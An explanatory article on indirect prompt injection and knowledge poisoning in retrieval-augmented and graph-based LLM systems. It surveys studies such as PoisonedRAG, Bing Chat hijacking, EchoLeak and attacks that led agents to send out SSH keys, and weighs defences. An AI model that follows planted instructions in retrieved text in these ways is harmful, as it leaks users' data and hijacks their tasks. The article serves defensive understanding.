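# Indirect Prompt Injection Through Retrieved Data and the Limits of Personas Set by Prompts

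## How LLM applications combine instructions, personas and retrieved text

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Without needing to interact with the model, the attacker writes instructions into material that the software will later fetch, such as a web page, an email or a product review. The model then acts on them as though the developer or the user had given them. This works because the model receives the fetched material and the developer's instructions in the same stream of text.

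The same arrangement makes personas fragile. Developers usually define an assistant's name, manner and forbidden subjects in the prompt. Because these instructions are text like any other, the rest of the text can displace them.

### A question about returns

Suppose a customer asks an online shoe shop's assistant whether they can return a pair of boots bought three weeks ago. The model reads the question as part of its context window, the single sequence of tokens that it reads at once. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, comes first in that sequence. Here it tells the assistant to go by the name Robin, keep its answers short and cheerful, discuss only the shop's goods and never promise a refund. These persona instructions give Robin a prompt-defined identity, meaning that its name, character and limits exist only because the prompt states them. With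 a different system prompt, the same model would be a maths tutor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a similar example in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, a system prompt that sets up a helpful and concise financial assistant.

The model cannot answer from its training alone, because the shop's returns policy was probably not in the training data and may have changed recently. The application therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a collection for passages relevant to a query and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2020 Facebook research team that wanted to reduce invented and outdated answers. Before any question comes in, software cuts the shop's policy pages, product descriptions and customer reviews into chunks, and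 an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, picks the few chunks whose vectors are closest, and adds them to the prompt with the question. Here it finds a paragraph of the returns policy, which allows unworn items to be returned within thirty days, and a review by someone who returned the same boots.

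Robin may still need the date of the order, which is stored in the shop's database. To let the model look it up, the developer provides a tool, which is an external function the model can call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the context window as text. An application that repeats this loop until it has finished a task is called an agent. If one of the tools can issue refunds, the model's output can trigger a payment.

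By the time Robin answers, the context window looks roughly like this:

| Role tag | What the text holds | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Robin's name, manner and limits; descriptions of the tools | The developer |
| User | The question about the boots | The customer |
| Tool | A paragraph of the returns policy | Shop staff |
| Tool | A review of the boots | Anyone with an account |
| Tool | The date of the order | The shop's database |
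| Assistant | The answer, one token at a time | The model |

The model receives all of its input as a single sequence of tokens. Role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, are part of that sequence. Developers train models to give these tags weight, but the tags do not enforce any separation between pieces of text. The software developer Simon Willison has reported on experiments in which models treated a passage according to its style rather than its tag. Some applications paste retrieved passages into the user's message without tagging them separately.

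The review is the row to worry about because a stranger wrote it, but such a row can cause trouble even when nobody means any harm. Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, describes a case from June 2024. Another developer had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil fond of snacks. The documentation did not cover the meaning of life, but a search by embeddings always returns the nearest match, however poor. In this case the match was an example in the release notes in which a user has a model play a gerbil, and the chatbot took on that character although its developer had not chosen it.

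### Injection, jailbreaking and knowledge poisoning

People often use "prompt injection" for several different things. In direct prompt injection, users try to override higher-ranking instructions through their own messages, as when a customer tells Robin to set the developer's rules aside. In indirect prompt injection, a stranger hides an instruction in content the system reads, such as a review. The shop stands to lose from the direct attack, but the indirect one may well harm the customer, who asked an innocent question and has no reason to suspect the answer. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker sends queries to the model, while an indirect attacker can alter a resource that the system will take in as it runs.

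Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get output that the model is supposed to refuse, such as help with a crime. It targets the model's safety training rather than an application's own rules, such as a shop's returns policy. Sources differ on how to distinguish it from prompt injection. Willison says prompt injection occurs only when an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes the two by their aim, with injection hijacking the system's task and jailbreaking getting past its guardrails. NIST classifies jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack. The two can also overlap, because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and in those products an injection can act as a jailbreak.

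The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection still matters to anyone buying protection. Willison gives the example of an email that asks a personal assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The email is an attack because of who sent it, but a filter trained on known jailbreaks would probably let it through, since forwarding sales figures is an ordinary request.

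Knowledge poisoning means adding false statements to a collection so that the system gives wrong answers, and it requires no instructions. If someone adds a sentence to the shop's help pages giving the returns period as a year, Robin will tell customers so while staying in character and following all the developer's rules. According to Mu and colleagues, the false text must resemble the expected question closely enough for the search to select it, and must then override what the model learned in training. An injected instruction must also be selected by the search, but it then works only if the model treats it as a command, whereas poisoned text only has to be accepted as fact. Even a defence that perfectly strips commands out of retrieved text would therefore leave the false returns period in place.

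(NIST uses "data poisoning" for tampering with the data that developers train a model on. That changes the model itself. Knowledge poisoning leaves the model as it was, and deleting the false passage removes the source of the error.)

### From a translation prompt to Bing Chat

The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Goodside's prompt asked for a French translation of a text that contained its own instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating the text. When Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks, GPT-3 still followed the instruction. A day after the first examples, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection". The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May, and a security firm had privately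 reported the flaw to OpenAI that month, but Willison's post made the term common.

Willison also traced the problem to developers building products by joining a fixed string of instructions to whatever the user typed. Within days, users were publicly exploiting this in a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had released, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got the bot to post threats and to recite its instructions, which set a minimal persona by telling it to be positive about remote work and to speak as "we".

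Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured two kinds of attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt*: goal hijacking, which makes the application print text of the attacker's choosing, and prompt leaking, which makes it print its own instructions. They tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of cases and leaking in 23.6%. The hijacking figure is for a hateful target sentence, and it rose to 70% with a harmless one. Hijacking succeeded in 13.8% of cases on the smallest GPT-3 model they tried and 58.6% on the most capable, which they took as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. However, the success rate did not rise steadily across the models in between, and all five models came from one family.

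An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal. It is the standard measure in this field, but it is easy to misread because it depends on what the testers count as success and how many tries they allow. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A low rate per attempt therefore offers less protection than it seems to, at least where an attacker can easily keep trying.

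In all of these cases the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text comes close to running a stranger's program.

The researchers tested three kinds of system. The first was a set of mock applications, where they could try attacks that would have been reckless elsewhere. These applications used OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, an assistant read a planted email and forwarded it to the contacts in the address book, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, the assistant stored part of the planted text in its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to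 look up the last conversation. It then followed the planted instructions again and went back to talking like a pirate.

The second system was a real product, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4. From a sidebar in the Edge browser, it could read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in parts of a page hidden from human visitors. In one session, a researcher playing an ordinary user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then made conversation, learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name, and used it when urging the user to follow a link. The hidden text contained a goal and an instruction to be discreet, but no suggested topics or techniques. Filtering did not help much, because Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed known jailbreak text but not when similar text came from the page.

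The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Injection was possible, but it depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much less effective in larger programs.

This was strong evidence that the attack was possible, but it gave little indication of how often it would succeed. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates because, they said, long interactive sessions are hard to score, though they reported that their prompts often worked at the first attempt. Bing Chat read files on their own machines instead of pages planted on the public web, so the tests did not cover whether a search engine would find the attacker's page and choose it over others. They disclosed the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft.

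### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send requests to a database. A carelessly written web application builds a request by inserting a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into an SQL command, so a visitor can enter text that the database will run as a further command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately, and the database treats whatever fills the blank only as a value.

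In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, a model that would take instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did this, but that model still followed instructions placed in the data. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

Prompt injection is still often compared to SQL injection. NIST explains that an LLM does not receive data and instructions through separate channels, and calls this "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and data differently,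 so a programmer can enforce the separation. Inside an LLM, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the data or train the model to prefer instructions from the right source, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

The two agencies agree on the cause. The analogy explains the problem correctly but misleads when used to choose a remedy. David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view an LLM is *inherently* confusable, so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. If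 the remaining risk is still too high, an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

To apply this advice in the shoe shop, the developer should assume that anyone who reviews the boots may end up giving Robin instructions, and should decide on that basis whether to give Robin the refund tool.

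## How retrieval brings injected instructions into the prompt

Instructions in a review can affect Robin only if the search adds that review to the model's prompt. For that to happen, the review has to rank above thousands of other passages for some customer's question, and most passages don't rank high enough for most questions.

### From source to prompt

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works published up to April 2026. In 42 of the 64 papers on attacks, the attacker starts by getting material into the collection before anyone searches it. To do this, the attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere that the software collects from, and doesn't need access to the model or the prompt.

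Many people have that ability. Anyone can put up a web page, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Many people can also add text to private collections. Customers write reviews and support tickets, anyone who knows an address can send it an email, and employees and contractors edit shared files. Some agents also save notes to a memory that they search in later sessions. Xu and colleagues list three published attacks that plant records in such a memory, where the records can affect the agent's plans and actions long after the original page or message is gone.

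It is hard to measure how often people plant instructions on public pages. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns, and found that many of the matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. After Google filtered these out, the remaining matches included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and some malicious attacks, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to passages of the study in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Still, Google mostly found individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks, without the more advanced methods in recent research. The scan left out social media, and a search for known patterns will miss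 new ones.

After collecting a page, the software splits it into passages. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in passage size, since the main point gets lost in large passages and small ones break up the meaning. Splitting also separates the text from its surroundings. Someone reading the shop's website sees a username, a star rating and a heading that marks the text as a customer review, but the model receives only the passage and any labels the developer attached. Outsiders may have written some of those labels, since people who upload files usually name them and people who post pictures usually write the descriptions.

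To rank the passages, the software compares their vectors with the vector of the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Real embedding models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about returning goods and the second for how much it is about boots. The customer's question about returning boots gets the vector (3, 4), which has length 5.

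| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a customer who returned the boots | (5, 12) | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| Returns policy | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Guide to caring for boots | (0, 1) | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Sandal review with a planted instruction | (−2, 1) | −2/11.18 ≈ −0.18 |

The software keeps the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 2, it keeps the review and the policy and leaves out the planted instruction, which scored lowest. But a stranger also wrote the highest-scoring passage. The score depends on what a passage is about, not on who wrote it or whether it is true.

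Many real systems use a second model, a reranker, to reorder the first results more carefully, and some search by keywords as well as by vectors. Others rank by the dot product q · d alone, which favours longer vectors. In the toy example, this would widen the review's lead over the policy to 63 against 24. These choices change which passages are retrieved, but they all favour relevant ones.

Finally, the software copies the selected passages from the database into the prompt, so the review becomes part of the context window.

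### Two conditions for harm

A planted text does harm only if the search selects it and the model then acts on it. Zou and colleagues treat these as separate conditions, and together they give the probability that an attack succeeds on a given question:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

As an invented example, suppose the search selects a planted review for 5% of customers' questions, and Robin follows the review's instruction in 40% of those cases. The attack then succeeds on 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of questions. If the attacker gets the review selected for 90% of questions, the attack succeeds on 36% of them, even though Robin still follows the instruction in only 40% of the cases where it is retrieved. To get back to about 2%, the developer would have to reduce that 40% to just over 2%.

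Published success rates can therefore measure different things. A test that places the planted text directly in the prompt measures only how often the model follows it, while a test that counts search results measures only how often the text is retrieved. How often the model follows planted text also depends on what else the search returned, since a model may respond differently to one planted passage among four legitimate ones than to five planted ones.

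### False answers in PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG is a knowledge poisoning attack that makes a system give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing without using any commands. Zou and colleagues tested it on three public collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from the web, with between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts each. They picked 100 factual questions per collection, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model, and in the harder version of the test had no access to the search software either.

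In that version, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Without the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. On the first collection, the attack succeeded on at least 88% of questions against each of seven other models. It also succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions when the collection was larger, with 21 million passages of Wikipedia. The attack was less successful against agents that search several times before answering, at 52% to 72%. It is also weaker against knowledge graphs, which the next section covers.

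The study tested each condition without the other, and the attack rarely succeeded. On Natural Questions, the collection with 2.7 million texts, texts made only to match the question took all five places in the results, but the system gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Texts made only to sway the model never appeared in the results, and the system gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time.

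The headline figures describe a severe case, though. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received no genuine text. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, genuine texts reappeared and the success rate fell. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate for the same method on Natural Questions with one planted text and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, compared with the 97% that five texts had achieved on that model. The attacker also knew each question in advance. That is realistic for "can I return these boots?", which hundreds of customers will ask in similar words, but less so for unusual questions.

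Simple defences had little effect. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only to between 79% and 93%. Filtering out duplicate texts changed nothing, because the planted texts all differed. Zou and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but the planted texts read normally. A threshold strict enough to catch most of them would also have removed a large share of the genuine ones.

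### Whether a search finds planted instructions

Chang and colleagues studied injected instructions and criticized earlier research because many experiments left out the search. In some, the user asked the assistant to respond to the "latest email", which was the malicious one. In others, the collection held only a single malicious text. Greshake and colleagues' test of Bing Chat also left out the search.

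Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, which covered subjects from finance to biomedicine and ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary queries per collection, they planted one text containing an instruction and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. When they planted the instruction unchanged, it never appeared in the top five in any collection.

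This is reassuring about careless attackers who plant bare instructions. Such an instruction is usually unrelated to anything a customer would ask, so it scores badly on relevance. A false statement about boots, however, is already relevant to questions about boots. In the PoisonedRAG study, false statements with nothing added to help them reach the search results still succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 100% of the time on another collection.

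The protection disappears when an attacker tailors the planted text to rank highly for a chosen query. Chang and colleagues automated this, and their single planted text reached the top five results almost every time in most of the collections. Eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, were similarly vulnerable on a collection of financial questions, and newer or larger models were no safer. The attack cost about $0.21 per targeted query with OpenAI's embedding model.

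Competition from genuine documents did make a difference. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document, roughly the score a planted text has to beat. In a medical collection where that score averaged 0.64, every attack succeeded. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents in the collection had no visible effect. A shop with one short paragraph on returns is therefore an easier target than one with a dozen good pages on the subject, no matter how many products either shop describes.

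Chang and colleagues conclude that a successful attacker probably also needs to know something about the system's embedding model, or guess well. Texts prepared with one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model, but texts prepared with OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

They then ran complete systems to see whether retrieval led to action. In question answering, one planted document made most of 11 open models give a fixed reply to almost any query, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable. In another test, a user asked a team of agents running on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, a single planted email caused the agents to send out SSH keys, the files that let a user log in to other computers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and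 newer models may well resist such instructions more often. That would lower the second factor in the formula but not the first.

### Instructions on social-web pages

An instruction planted by a stranger usually sits inside a forum thread, blog post or other page about an ordinary subject, and the search may select the page for that subject. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc to test this. It consists of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, each with a harmless counterpart for comparison. The pages carry the instructions in five ways, including in text that a browser does not display, in image descriptions, in labels meant for screen readers, and in wording disguised with invisible characters.

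The success rates below measure the main outcome, which is whether the model follows a planted instruction. Guo and Wei separately measured how far an attacker could push chosen pages up the rankings. The system retrieved five passages by default, using either keywords or vectors, and passed them to one of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the retrieved text.

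| Where the instruction sat | No defence | Hidden text removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

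Without defences, the models followed the planted instruction in about a quarter of cases despite the warning in the prompt. This rate cannot be compared directly with PoisonedRAG's 97% because, as Xu and colleagues point out, studies in this field differ in what the attacker knows and how much text the attacker may plant.

The two cleaning steps work on different kinds of page. Removing hidden text cuts attack success by more than half for the first three kinds but does almost nothing about invisible characters. Normalisation, which strips out invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with standard ones, more than halves success for that last kind and has almost no effect on the others. The last column adds a third measure, in which the system regenerates any sentence of the answer that does not cite a retrieved passage.

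Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, documentation pages and forum threads. With all defences in place, the original injected instructions succeeded 4.3% of the time, and a set that testers had adapted to get past the defences succeeded 5.4% of the time. The defences ranked in the same order as before. The adapted set was not a worst case, because Guo and Wei left testing against attackers who fully know the system's prompts to future work.

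### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use a single email to extract confidential information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers questions by drawing on a user's emails, documents and chats. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read it while going through the user's mail, followed the instructions, gathered sensitive internal data and concealed where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click on anything or even open the message. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

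Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and had fixed the flaw by the time both companies made it public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because the type of flaw was so new. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June, according to the public database GCVE (2025).

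EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but nobody has shown that criminals used it, and the public accounts give no success rate. Both conditions were met outside a laboratory, in a collection that any outsider with an email address could add to. Gruss traced the flaw to agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", that is, in a shared context window.

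Microsoft's repair closed this route but did not solve the wider problem. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned of SearchLeak, another flaw that could expose emails and files through Copilot's search. The injected text arrived through a link that the victim had to click. Google's office assistant also draws on many sources of data, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company cannot solve injection once and then stop working on it.

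### Defences at the retrieval stage

Developers can act before the model reads anything. Cleaning hidden text is the cheapest place to start. In Guo and Wei's tests, removing it added about 3% to the response time and normalising characters less than 0.5%. The two steps together slightly worsened the ranking of genuine results and lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Cleaning has an obvious limit, however. Of the attacks that still succeeded, Guo and Wei class 49% as plain commands in the visible text of the page. Software cannot delete these as hidden material, and deleting every sentence that looks like a command would ruin recipes, manuals and returns policies. (Classifiers that scan passages for injected commands, covered in a later section, try to tell the two apart.)

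A second defence is to record provenance, which is where each passage came from, who wrote it and when. The shop could then answer questions about returns only from pages written by its staff, and use reviews only for questions about fit and comfort. Provenance also helps after an attack. Xu and colleagues describe methods that trace a bad answer to the passages responsible, so that the owner can remove them. They argue such records are a sounder basis for defence than searching for odd-looking text, because recent planted texts are fluent and resemble the rest of the collection. Yet only 4 of the 56 defence papers in their survey focus on protecting or repairing the collection itself. Even with provenance, a correct record of the author does not make a passage true, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account gets the same trust as the employee.

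Access rights can limit who writes to a collection or what the assistant reads. Limiting who writes reduces the chance that planted text gets in, but a shop that wants customer reviews has to let customers write them. Limiting what the assistant reads reduces the damage if an injection succeeds. If Robin can look up only the orders of the customer in the conversation, an injected instruction cannot make it reveal another customer's orders. This helps less when one user has access to a lot of data. An office assistant that reads only what its user may read can still pass all of it to an outsider, so permissions alone do not prevent an attack like EchoLeak.

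The fourth defence limits how much a planted passage can influence the answer if it gets through. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe one version, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one passage can affect how it treats the rest. In RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and the software then combines the answers.

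For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers from each passage by voting. Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, six lead to the answer "thirty days", one leads to "fourteen days" and two contain nothing relevant. "Thirty days" leads by five votes. The planted passage can add only one vote, whatever it contains, so it cannot change the result. In general, planted passages cannot change the result if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

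Free-form answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "thirty days" and "you have a month", can mean much the same. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods. In the first, the software extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. In the second, the model computes next-token probabilities separately for each passage, and the software adds up each token's probabilities before choosing one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

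These limits allow a guarantee that also covers attacks the testers did not think of. For each question, Xiang and colleagues worked out the set of answers the system could give, whatever an attacker wrote in one of ten passages, and checked whether even the worst answer was correct. It was correct for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and for 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. The system may still answer the other questions correctly, but the method does not guarantee it. Against actual injection attacks, the system did much better than the guarantee. On one set of questions, the attacks' success rate against a Llama 2 model fell from 97% to 12% with keywords and to 5% with combined probabilities. Without an attack, accuracy was usually close to that of an ordinary system, but answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

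The guarantee assumes that few passages are planted and that useful genuine passages outnumber them. It falls to zero when five of ten passages are planted, and it would offer nothing in the original PoisonedRAG test, where every retrieved passage could be planted. Xiang and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. The guarantee also covers only the quality of the final answer. If the model could call tools while reading each passage, a planted instruction might trigger a refund before the vote.

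The second assumption is harder to meet with a small collection. The shoe shop states its returns period in only one paragraph, so a single planted review with a different period is enough to tie the vote.

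## How knowledge graphs alter what injected text can do

The searches described so far copy passages into the prompt nearly verbatim. GraphRAG first uses a model to turn the documents into a graph of entities, relations and summaries, then answers from that graph. Planted text therefore has to survive this conversion before it can reach the model that writes the answer. This weakens some attacks, but it also means a single false statement can make many answers wrong.

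### From passages to a graph

Suppose a town runs an assistant for visitors. One page in its collection gives the Harbour Museum's opening time as ten o'clock. Another explains that the only way into the old lighthouse is through the museum. When a visitor asks what time the lighthouse opens, neither page is enough on its own, and a vector search could easily find the second and miss the first. Developers use GraphRAG for multi-hop questions like this one, whose answers depend on several linked facts.

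The software builds the graph before anyone asks a question. It splits the pages into passages, and a model lists the entities in each passage (the museum, the lighthouse) and the relations between them (visitors enter the lighthouse through the museum), with a short description of each. The software then merges these lists, so a museum mentioned on five pages becomes a single entity whose description combines material from all five. Next, an algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, such as the attractions around the harbour, and a model writes a summary of each community.

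When a question x comes in, the system looks up the most relevant parts of the graph and adds them to the prompt. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, write this context as

z = (V(x), R(x), S(x), T(x))

where V(x) stands for the entities that best match the question, R(x) for their relations, S(x) for the community summaries and T(x) for the original passages. This is local search, and it would link the lighthouse to the museum and the museum to ten o'clock. For broad questions, such as what to do at the harbour on a wet day, the system can use global search, which works from the community summaries.

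Suppose a blogger writes that the museum opens at noon, and the software collects the post. The extracting model reads the post first, while building the graph, and may drop the claim, record it separately or blend it into the museum's description. The answering model later reads the result, perhaps along with the original post. If the claim is in the description, the description may not show that it came from a blogger.

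Yingyan He's (2026) master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, demonstrates this second route. The system answered questions about UK building regulations using LightRAG, an open-source variant that combines a graph with ordinary vector search. A filter allowed passages into the prompt only if they came from documents on an approved list. To measure how much the filter reduced accuracy, Yingyan He added a genuine amendment to the collection, left it off the list, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. Without the amendment, the system answered 3 correctly. When the amendment was indexed but its passages were filtered out, the system answered 17 correctly, one more than when the amendment was on the list.

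The filter removed the amendment's passages, but the amendment's content still reached the model. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that could be traced in the prompt. That wording appeared in the entity or relation descriptions for 14 of them, and never among the passages. Planted text reached the model the same way. Yingyan He captured the prompts for two attacked questions three times each, and the false claim was in the descriptions every time, although the filter had removed every planted passage.

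### Why ordinary poisoning loses force

Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers to expected questions, on ordinary RAG and on two graph systems. They used four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions and planted five texts per question. One set, MuSiQue, is a public set of general-knowledge questions, and the other three each cover one field.

| Question set | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
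|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. The first is that extraction rewrites the text. The extracting model may leave out the misleading part of a planted text, and when it sees genuine and planted statements together, it tends to write the accurate description. The second is that retrieval favours entities with many relations. Dozens of pages may mention the museum, so it has many relations, but an entrance that exists only in one planted post has very few and is unlikely to reach the prompt. They don't measure how much each reason contributes to the drop.

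The table counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including mistakes the system would have made anyway. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only answers that supported the attacker's chosen claim, and found a steeper drop. Averaged over three question sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8% of the time on ordinary RAG, 40.1% in GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% in its global search.

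When Yingyan He ran a version of PoisonedRAG against LightRAG, it succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. An answer counted as a success only if it contained the false value and omitted the true one. But about 60% of the answers omitted the true value, which is close to the results in the LightRAG column above. The attacks may have done much the same damage in both studies and been scored differently.

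### One false relation, many questions

Visitors may ask when the lighthouse opens, where to buy a ticket and whether a wheelchair can get in. All three answers depend on the relation between the lighthouse and the museum, so a single false relation that puts the entrance at the ferry terminal instead can make all three wrong. PoisonedRAG would need separate texts for each question.

Liang and colleagues designed an attack around such shared relations. It also exploits the preference for well-connected entities, which applies equally to false entities with enough connections. Against GraphRAG, it succeeded on 76% to 96% of questions in the four sets, even though the attacker could see neither the collection nor the graph. When the attacker knew the relevant part of the graph, success reached 98.2% on the cyber-security questions. Each planted relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions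 on average, and answers to other questions did not change. Quadrupling the size of the MuSiQue collection reduced success only from 92.5% to 89.2%.

Some of this efficiency comes from the choice of questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the saving in planted text depends on the target questions sharing relations. They assembled their MuSiQue question set using the dataset's own labels for shared relations. An attacker targeting one unusual question would gain less.

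Other researchers have had less success with the same attack. Chen and colleagues also reached about 80% on MuSiQue in local search, but across three question sets they averaged 53.8% in local search and 10.7% in global search. In the building-regulations study, poisoning aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for poisoning aimed at the passages. Yingyan He had registered the opposite prediction before running any attacks. The thesis is not a straight replication, because it used an adapted version of the attack that lacked one of the more effective elements. Still, the 98% figure looks more like the top of a wide range than a typical result.

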